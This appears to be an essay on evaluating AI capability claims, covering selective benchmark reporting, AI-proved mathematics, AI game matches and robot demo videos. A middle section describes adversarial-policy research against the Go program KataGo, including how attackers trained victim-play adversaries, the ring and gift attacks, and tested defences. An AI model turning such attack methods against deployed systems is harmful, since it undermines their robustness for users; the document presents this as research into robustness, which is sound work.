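Companies can select benchmark scores as easily as samples. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives several examples from 2024. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it reported 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It had let GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, and compared the result with scores other models had achieved without this step. Tested the same way as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. The announcement covered six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Opus, and Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four.

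Anthropic had also made a favourable comparison, setting Opus beside scores from the original GPT-4 of March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan doesn't think such comparisons are necessarily deceptive, since companies update their models often and outsiders struggle to find the right one to test. He also finds that the scores in announcements are almost always correct. Readers go wrong when they treat the chosen scores as a fair sample of all the scores a company could have reported.

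### What public access changes

After ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of November 2022, readers could check striking examples for themselves. When people shared screenshots in 2024 of chatbots miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", a sceptical reader could ask the same question several times and count the mistakes. Someone who wants a model for a particular job can try it on twenty cases from that job, which is often more useful than any published example.

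The conversations that people post online are a poor sample of what these systems produce. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and they post answers that are brilliant, absurd or alarming, while few would post an adequate summary of a meeting. An answer that a model gives once in 100,000 conversations will turn up many times a day, and each person who posts it can honestly say that it came on the first try. Public access makes a claimed ability easy to check, but other people's posts can't be used to estimate a success rate.

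Many of the most impressive demonstrations of 2026 came from models that companies had not released, so the public could not use them. Outsiders were in much the same position as GPT-2's first readers, except that in mathematics they could check the output.

### Proofs that anyone can check

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic turned advanced mathematics into what Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* called "an unusual form of marketing". Proofs have a great advantage over stories and videos as showcases because a computer can check them. A mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program then confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine found the proof, or on how many failed attempts came before it.

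One example is the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It roughly states that waves never stay extremely focused for long, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. Human mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension, which also settled two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), the company had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, and later published both. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation.

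In December Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space around in a regular way. It asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, and Claude constructed one that does not. A Lean check guarantees only the statement typed into Lean, which could have been an easier relative of the famous problem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, confirmed that it was the famous problem. The statement was about Hilbert spaces, and not only the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. The auditors also rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate proof checkers. Two human-written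 preprints from 2023 had reached the opposite conclusion about Hilbert spaces, and Claude's theorem shows that both are wrong.

People checked a third result. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without randomness. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

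All three existence claims are as secure as such claims get, because a lucky guess could not produce proofs like these.

Proof checkers don't test whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloomberg Opinion's *OpenAI’s Latest ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) recounts that GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers. The website that listed the problems as open was out of date. The solutions were correct and so would have passed a Lean check, but they were evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at solving open problems.

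A Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may therefore be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

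### How many problems the models tried

A proof checker also makes it easier to select successful results. A company can give a model thousands of problems, discard every proof that fails the check and publish the rest. This is a sensible way to do mathematics, since one correct proof settles a problem permanently. But readers cannot work out the model's success rate from a list of solved problems.

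In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an early version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* objected that the company had not mentioned its unsuccessful attempts or the problems it had failed to solve. The full cost is close to $2,000 if Astra solved ten problems out of twelve, but could be many times higher if it solved ten out of a thousand. In the second case, Astra would probably fail on any particular problem a mathematician wanted solved.

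On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it had not yet released the proofs. The advisory group (AGMAI) surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that laboratories publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It also recommends that laboratories releasing many results at once explain how they chose the problems and report how many others of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

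OpenAI released its results a week later, this time stating how many problems it had posed. The release contained 722 papers covering 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9%. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. The model would probably have solved more problems with more attempts, so 9% is not necessarily its limit.

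The figure is also hard to interpret because some of the 372 are major advances rather than full solutions. For instance, the model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still a remarkable result. OpenAI also did not list the problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot tell whether it failed on the hardest problems, in particular fields or more or less at random. Only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean proofs. By thezvi's count, OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 papers, all from the group without Lean proofs.

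OpenAI's statement on the local smoothing conjecture, as relayed by IT之家, includes the dates and the proofs but not the number of other problems or failed attempts. Even a thorough audit of the invariant subspace proof cannot supply that number, because a finished proof contains no record of the problems the model failed to solve. Anthropic had been more forthcoming in August about a different result. Its staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic (2026) reported that it failed. In the attempt, Claude raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

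The best way to measure a success rate is to have someone other than the developer choose the problems. Eleven mathematicians did this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently gave proofs for all ten, two of which survived expert review. OpenAI tried an internal model and at first judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, then six, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one. On a second set of problems, the best model got six or seven out of ten basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Ten problems are too few for a precise rate, and the February models are far weaker than those of the autumn. But these results include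 every failure, and they show that a model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its proof was correct.

The October release is good evidence of range within mathematics, since its results run from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. It is weaker evidence about work outside mathematics, where there is often no precise question and no program that can check the answer. In comments included in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the writer Cal Newport compares the laboratories' focus on mathematics to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight.

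### How much of the work was human

People can contribute to an AI proof by choosing the problem, prompting the model, recognising a good idea in its output, and checking and rewriting the argument. The 2026 results vary considerably in how much of this work people did.

Newport was commenting on an earlier OpenAI result, the disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI said that a general-purpose model, which it had been testing on a collection of Erdős problems, had solved the problem autonomously. According to Newport, professional mathematicians then found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote it as a shorter, more conventional proof. Both accounts can be accurate, because the model produced the mathematical idea and people did much of the work of making it readable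 to other mathematicians.

People prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results together with the model. Claude at first expressed scepticism about its own result on the zeta function and reached it after what Anthropic calls "some encouraging prompts". Anthropic published detailed transcripts, so readers can check whether those prompts included any mathematics. The company credits Claude with the proof for the invariant subspace problem and says that its researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. According to a November 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the ideas behind their spanning tree algorithm were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. The three had little reason to understate their own part, so their statement is more credible than a similar one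 from a company selling the model.

Choosing the problem can be a larger contribution than it looks. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after OpenAI announced its August results, users got two publicly available models, Sol and Fable, to prove one of them, the existence of "nonsofic" groups, a long-standing question in algebra. thezvi concludes that often the only obstacle is that nobody has asked a model the right question. These users knew that a solution was within reach, which nobody had known before. Prompts can supply similar confidence artificially. In its October runs, OpenAI told the model that it was meant to solve each problem even if the problem was "open".

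The model also builds on earlier human work, which announcements may leave out. Two recent papers had made progress towards the result on nonsofic groups. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio complained to Scientific American that OpenAI's initial press release did not mention them, though he thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to give proper credit in the paper.

The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried a more exact kind of disclosure after GPT-5 solved an open problem in algebraic geometry for him. He labelled every paragraph of the resulting paper as written by a human or an AI and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* praises the transparency but points out that labelling takes a lot of time and the line between human and AI writing is not always clear, since a person still writes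 the prompts and selects and corrects the output.

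## Matches against champions, and opponents trained to beat the machine

Failures are much harder to hide in a public match than in a set of published proofs. A company can leave out the problems its model failed to solve, but once the organisers of a match have announced a date and an opponent, everyone will find out how many games were played and who won them. The opponent also wants the machine to fail. A Go champion spends hours looking for the kind of position that a program handles worst, whereas nobody was trying to make GPT-2 write a bad story about unicorns.

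Before a match, the organisers still choose the rules, the interface that presents the game to the machine, the opponent and the number of games. They also choose the date, so they can wait until private tests go well.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo first beat a professional in a private match in October 2015, when it defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil at DeepMind's headquarters in London. The public heard about it three months later. DeepMind might not have announced the match if AlphaGo had lost.

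DeepMind (2016) published the dates, rules and broadcasting plans for AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol more than two weeks ahead. The two sides played ordinary Go without a handicap, and each had two hours per game plus three 60-second countdown periods. Several leading professionals expected Lee to win. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, thought Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was only as strong as it had been against Fan Hui, but wasn't sure how much it had improved since.

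DeepMind had also committed to playing all five games even if one side won the first three. AlphaGo did win the first three, so it would have finished with a perfect record if the match had stopped once it was decided. Lee won the fourth. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half, but Lee then found a brilliant move, number 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. One commentator, Song Taegon, thought Lee had learned to read the program better. Another commentator, whom Hassabis quotes, said AlphaGo seemed to make a similar mistake at move 48 of the last game. AlphaGo still won that game, which was close, after 280 moves.

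The match showed that a program could beat a top professional on even terms, but it was less informative about how often. A program with only a 34% chance of winning each game would still win at least four out of five about one time in twenty. The following winter, a stronger version won all 60 of its online games against professionals, which raises the lower bound on the chance of winning each game from 34% to 95%.

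The record of the games in a match can also be more revealing than the score. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players learn from an early age to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the recollections of David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team and says that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error. The move helped win the game, and professionals now consider it reasonable. It is good evidence that a program can find a strong idea that human experts had overlooked.

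### OpenAI Five and a restricted game

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. OpenAI Five controlled each of its five heroes with a copy of the same neural network. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil.

OpenAI Five and the champions it faced did not play the full game of Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the restrictions. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts bought the program's items and set the order in which its heroes gained abilities. A human looks at a screen and clicks around the map, whereas OpenAI Five received everything its team could see at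 once, as about 16,000 values, 7.5 times a second. It reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human time of about 250.

Berner and colleagues do not think the interface gave the program much of an advantage. The limit on heroes matters more for a claim about breadth. OpenAI (2019) had spent several weeks training the program with up to 25 heroes. It learned to play the new ones better than about 95% of human players, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match. In a smaller experiment, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, so the program may have been able to learn the full game. OpenAI retired it from competition without testing this.

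The choice of heroes can decide a game almost by itself. In August 2018 an earlier version played a best-of-three match against five very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. It won the first two games with heroes it picked by estimating its chances with every possible line-up. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience pick the program's heroes, and they deliberately chose a bad combination. According to OpenAI (2018), the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost after about 36 minutes.

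Berner and colleagues list 24 public and private games against OpenAI's own staff, audience members and strong teams. OpenAI Five lost five of them, all in August 2018. The first loss was the game in which the audience picked the heroes. The program then lost two out of three private games to the professional Team Secret, and later that month it lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. A few days before the championship, OpenAI had dropped an unusual rule that allowed several couriers, the units that carry items to the heroes. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* denies that this change caused the losses and says the program needed more training and bug fixes.

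OpenAI Five then won ten private games in a row against three professional teams before it met OG. OpenAI credits the improvement to eight times as much training compute. The private wins gave OpenAI good reason to expect to beat OG, so the final was much less of a gamble than it looked to spectators. The two wins against OG alone give a lower bound of just 22% on the program's chance of beating OG in a game. Counting all twelve straight wins makes a much higher figure plausible, although the program kept training between matches and the opponents varied.

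### Four days open to everyone

Berner and colleagues write that winning one match against champions does not prove that the program broadly understands what human opponents can come up with. OpenAI therefore let anyone play against it from 18 to 21 April 2019. The day after the match, the AI researcher Irpan (2019) predicted in *OpenAI Finals* that somebody would find a trick the program couldn't handle. He also noticed that opponents had reason to report their results selectively. A professional team that could beat the program consistently would get a lot of free publicity, while a team that failed did not have to tell anyone. OpenAI avoided this problem by automatically publishing the results of all games.

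OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. The human players abandoned 3,140 of these games, sometimes before the main game had started. Berner and colleagues count the abandoned games as wins because people usually quit when they are losing, though a few may have had technical problems. Without these games, the win rate is 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 program, 42 times in total. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win, by a professional team from Thailand, came after 459 games, and that most of the people who beat the program held the game's highest rank. Chollet's summary, that ordinary players found reliable ways to win within days, therefore gives the players too much credit. But one team did win ten games, and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota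 2* says that it consistently used "split-pushing", attacking in several parts of the map at once to avoid a large battle. This looks like a real weakness, which accounts for almost a quarter of the program's losses but hardly affects its overall win rate because so few teams used the tactic.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. That seems right, but the players had only four days to look for one.

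### AlphaStar, with and without a camera

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build up an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden from them. In January 2019 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaStar had won all ten of its games against two professionals, TLO and MaNa, the previous month. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) notes that the games used a single map and a slightly outdated version of the game designed for AI research. The writer Gwern points out that AlphaStar could play only one of the three "races", Protoss, and that Protoss was not TLO's speciality.

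AlphaStar also had an easier view of the game. Human players see a small part of the map and must keep moving a camera, but the ten versions of AlphaStar that won these games could see everything visible to their side at once. DeepMind then made a new version that had to use a camera. MaNa beat it in a live game by scouting carefully and building an army to counter the unit it favoured. A reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) objected that the headline should have reported two records, 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it.

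That would have been a better headline, though one game does not show that the camera made the difference. DeepMind still rated the new agent very highly. Packt's *Google DeepMind's AI AlphaStar beats StarCraft II pros TLO and MaNa* reports that, in DeepMind's analysis, the earlier agents had shifted their attention around the map about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the professionals. This suggests that the wider view was not the main reason they won, though it may have helped. It is also hard to calculate a success rate from the ten wins, because they were spread across several agents with different strategies.

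By October, DeepMind (2019) had removed most of these restrictions. The new AlphaStar could play all three races, used a camera view, and had tighter limits, which TLO had helped to set, on how quickly it could act. It played on the game's official server with the same maps and conditions as everyone else. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that this version was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players and was in the top league with each race.

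Ranking above 99.8% of players is a more modest result than "10–1 against professionals", since the best players are in the remaining 0.2%. But it is much stronger evidence that AlphaStar could play StarCraft II in general, because DeepMind no longer chose the map and the program had to play many different opponents.

### AlphaZero and the range of a method

AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were each trained to play one game. DeepMind followed AlphaGo with AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It beat leading programs in all three games.

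DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate neural network for each one, and the chess network could not play Go. Only the method was therefore broad. It was still an important advance on Deep Blue, because DeepMind's researchers did not have to supply new strategic knowledge for each game.

Even the method has been shown to work only on a certain kind of game. Chess, shogi and Go all have two players who take turns, exact rules and no hidden information, and a computer can easily play millions of practice games. Berner and colleagues expect their own method to work for any game between two opposing teams that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Few jobs outside games meet that condition. Whether a single trained system can cope with a game it has never seen is a separate question, which researchers now study mainly with language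 models.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Opponents can search for weaknesses more thoroughly when they have more time and information. When the poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, its developers gave the players a log at the end of each day showing every hand it had held. This was a great help, since poker players normally see only a fraction of their opponents' hands, but they still lost. Lee Sedol had five games to study AlphaGo, whereas a machine can practise against a copy of its opponent for millions of moves.

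Training opponents to beat a particular game program makes it possible to test its worst-case strength, which matches rarely reveal. Worst-case strength is the program's win rate against whichever opponent is best at beating it, while average-case strength is its win rate against the opponents it usually meets. Champions are a reasonable test of average-case strength at the highest level, but they train mostly to beat other people.

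*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) examines the worst-case performance of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned much as AlphaZero did. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

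The researchers trained an attacking program, or adversary, that could only place stones and pass like any other player. It could not read KataGo's weights, but the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can.

1. A program like KataGo normally learns by playing itself. The adversary instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games, a method that Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It therefore learned to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
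2. When the adversary looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. A normal program assumes that the opponent thinks as it does, which would have been a mistake here.
3. The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo. The researchers started it against an early, weaker version and moved it on to a harder one whenever it won often enough. Later they also increased the amount of search that KataGo could do.

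The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Once the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

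Another adversary, trained against the corrected KataGo, found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates positions. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it, which wins the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones.

The ring attack, which Wang and colleagues call cyclic, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

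The adversary otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary. Rating systems that give each player a single number for strength cannot represent this cycle. This is a problem for AI developers, who often track progress by rating new programs against older ones.

### Other programs, and a human attacker

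Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against two other superhuman Go programs without any further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently. An ordinary player as weak as this adversary would almost never beat either program.

The attack worked much better when a person used it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the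 same idea against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

A human was able to adapt the adversary's ring strategy to different games and different programs, so the adversary had not just memorised a sequence of moves that KataGo answered badly. The ring is a general strategy, and strong Go programs share a weakness against it.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

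Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retested this defence after much more training and also tested two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
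| Practice from attack positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on such positions for a year and never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further and raised its win rate back up to 92%, using only 8% of the compute used for the defence. With 6% as much compute as KataGo's training, they also found a different attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the capture. This attack is much less effective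 when KataGo searches more.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time once it had a moderate amount of search. But it seems to have learned each variant of the ring separately. The last adversary, which had used 26% as much compute as the defended KataGo, won again by putting a smaller group of its own stones inside the ring, a difference that hardly matters to a human player. A new adversary that was not part of this process needed less than 5% as much compute to win.

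The third defence replaced the network itself. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a way of judging groups that works locally but fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players. It then lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it, and also lost a few to the original adversary, which had never played a program of this type.

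The transformer result rules out the convolutional network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. If the program never builds or attacks large rings, neither side gets practice at judging them. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, finding attacks with less computation so that a defender can practise against many more of them, and letting the defender keep learning during an attack.

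### How much the blind spot matters

Tseng and colleagues conclude that even strongly superhuman average play does not make a system robust. Their best evidence is how simple the mistake is. Amateurs can quickly learn to see that a ring of stones is in danger. KataGo plays far better than any professional in ordinary games, yet it failed to learn this properly from a great many examples, a failure we would never expect of a human champion.

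The weakness in KataGo is easy to overstate. Many players had used the program for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness before. The adversaries needed a lot of specialised training, and their success rate often fell sharply when the defender searched more, from 81% to 4% in one case. KataGo is also as strong as before against opponents who don't know how to exploit the weakness, so it matters little to a student who uses the program to review games against other students.

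The comparison with humans is not entirely fair either. Nobody can freeze a copy of Lee Sedol and train an opponent against it for millions of moves, so we don't know what strange weaknesses that opponent would find. KataGo also had to play with fixed weights, whereas a person who lost a large ring of stones in one game would be careful about rings in the next.

The weakest of these objections is that an adversary takes a lot of computation to train. That protects a program only until someone finds the attack, because a good player can then learn it from game records and use it without a computer. The effect of extra search is a better objection, at least for the program that went through nine rounds of training, but the last adversary in that series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

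The implications for AI systems outside Go are less clear. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves and the programs are already far better than people. A chatbot has to handle any text a user can type. But a general-purpose system learns from a much wider range of material than games against itself, so it may not share the gap that self-play seems to leave. The Go experiments cannot show whether such systems are more or less vulnerable than Go programs. A system's average score cannot show this either, since KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal its weakness.

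## Robot videos and live stage shows

The record of a Go game contains every move, so anyone can replay it and check how the winner won. Robot videos are harder to check because they show only what the camera captured in the footage the company chose to keep. For example, a video can show a robot loading a dishwasher but leave out the person in the next room who is controlling its arms.

### What a clip can leave out

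| What the clip may leave out | Why it matters | What a viewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person may have done the seeing and deciding | Which scenes the robot did alone, and what any operator controlled |
| Playback speed | At four times normal speed, a slow robot looks as quick as a person | The speed of each shot |
| Number of takes | A robot that usually fails will still produce a good take eventually | How many takes the crew filmed and how many succeeded |
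| A prepared room | The robot may have practised with these objects in these positions | Whether the room and the objects were new to the robot |
| Rehearsed or recorded motion | The robot may repeat a fixed sequence whatever is in front of it | Where the motion came from, and whether the robot reacts to its surroundings |
| Rendered images | There may be no robot | Whether a real machine made the movements on screen |

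Viewers can't tell how often a robot succeeds if a video leaves out other takes, or how well it would work elsewhere if the room was prepared for it. A sped-up video still shows that the robot can do the task, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, says that robots are usually very slow, partly for safety. He also advises viewers to doubt that a robot is acting autonomously unless its makers explicitly say so.

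A video of a rendered robot does not show that a real robot has performed the task even once. In June 2026 Qualia, a small robotics software company, posted a video of a humanoid walking into a kitchen and washing the dishes. The caption promised robots that work "on the floor, not in a demo". When viewers asked about the humanoid, the founder, Fabian Kerj, replied that it was "not a real robot" and that his company did not build hardware. Futurism's *Bot What It Seems* compares the clip with Tesla's announcement of its own humanoid in 2021, when an actor in a bodysuit danced on stage in place of a robot.

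### Operators out of sight

By October 2024 Tesla had real robots, and at an event near Los Angeles that month its Optimus humanoids served drinks, chatted with guests and played rock, paper, scissors. Bloomberg reported a few days later that staff had remotely overseen many of these interactions, although the robots could walk without outside control. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* describes hidden human help as a pattern beyond Tesla. Futurism's *I Get Knocked Down* describes a later clip that appears to show an Optimus reeling backwards and collapsing as its operator takes off a headset.

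The 2024 event was still decent evidence about Tesla's hardware. The robots stayed upright among guests, and their hands worked well enough for a human operator to serve drinks. The remaining task was to write or train software that could replace the operator, which may be most of the work.

The Norwegian-American company 1X launched its home robot NEO in October 2025 and called it "consumer-ready". When The Wall Street Journal tested NEO that month, a remote operator steered it from another room of the building. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes as autonomous, one of NEO getting the door and one of it putting away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied that everything the company's video presented as AI was fully autonomous. An AFP report in The Standard later said, without qualification,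 that a person had steered NEO. That is true of the Journal's test but not, if Børnich is right, of the labelled scenes.

Labelling individual scenes, as 1X did, is good practice. Teleoperation also has a legitimate purpose, since recordings of a person doing chores through the robot become training data for its software. Customers can also book a 1X employee to teleoperate NEO through a chore it doesn't know.

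### Ten videos and their labels

On 28 October 2026, Token Runner looked for statements that the robot was acting by itself in ten videos from six robot makers and on the makers' own pages about them. It found one for three videos, all from Figure, and a partial label for one from AgiBot. It found none for three videos from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTech. It did not check the tenth, from 1X, because the video had no captions. None of the videos indicated when a person was steering the robot.

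Ten videos are a very small sample, and six of them came from two companies. Token Runner describes them as the makers' most-watched videos, but only four had passed a million views on YouTube. The 30% that claimed autonomy is not a reliable estimate for robot videos in general. It mostly reflects which companies label their videos, as Figure does and several of its rivals often don't.

When a company labels a demonstration "autonomous", viewers have only its word for it, and the term has no fixed meaning. A robot may choose all its own movements while an engineer arranges the objects, gives each instruction and stands ready with an emergency stop. It may also have failed repeatedly in earlier takes. Figure has at least published a strict rule for its own tests, under which any attempt counts as a failure if a person has to step in for safety.

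The lack of an "autonomous" label on a robot video is weak evidence of teleoperation. Companies want credit for autonomy, so a missing label is a reason for suspicion when the robot is washing dishes. It matters less when the robot does a somersault, because no operator could adjust every joint fast enough to land one, so the robot's own software must be keeping its balance. A more useful question in that case is whether the robot was following a recorded movement. Unitree labelled a post in September 2026 "Fully Autonomous" but gave no such label to its launch of the H2-X in October, and Token Runner could not confirm whether anyone was steering that robot.

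### Half the vaults

Boston Dynamics has been unusually open about its failed takes. Its *Leaps, Bounds, and Backflips* describes the filming of a 2021 video in which two Atlas robots run, jump and vault around a parkour course and finish with synchronised backflips. Atlas got the vault right about half of the time. On the other runs it cleared the beam, lost its balance and fell backwards. Most people would find the vault far easier than the backflip, but Atlas has no spine or shoulder blades to help it, its torso is heavy and its arm joints are comparatively weak.

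Ben Stephens, who led the work on Atlas's controls, explained that small chances of failure add up over the routine, which lasts almost 90 seconds. If the routine had 20 moves besides the vault and each succeeded 97% of the time, Atlas would complete all 20 about 54% of the time and the whole routine, including the vault, about 27% of the time. The crew would need nearly four takes on average to get a clean one.

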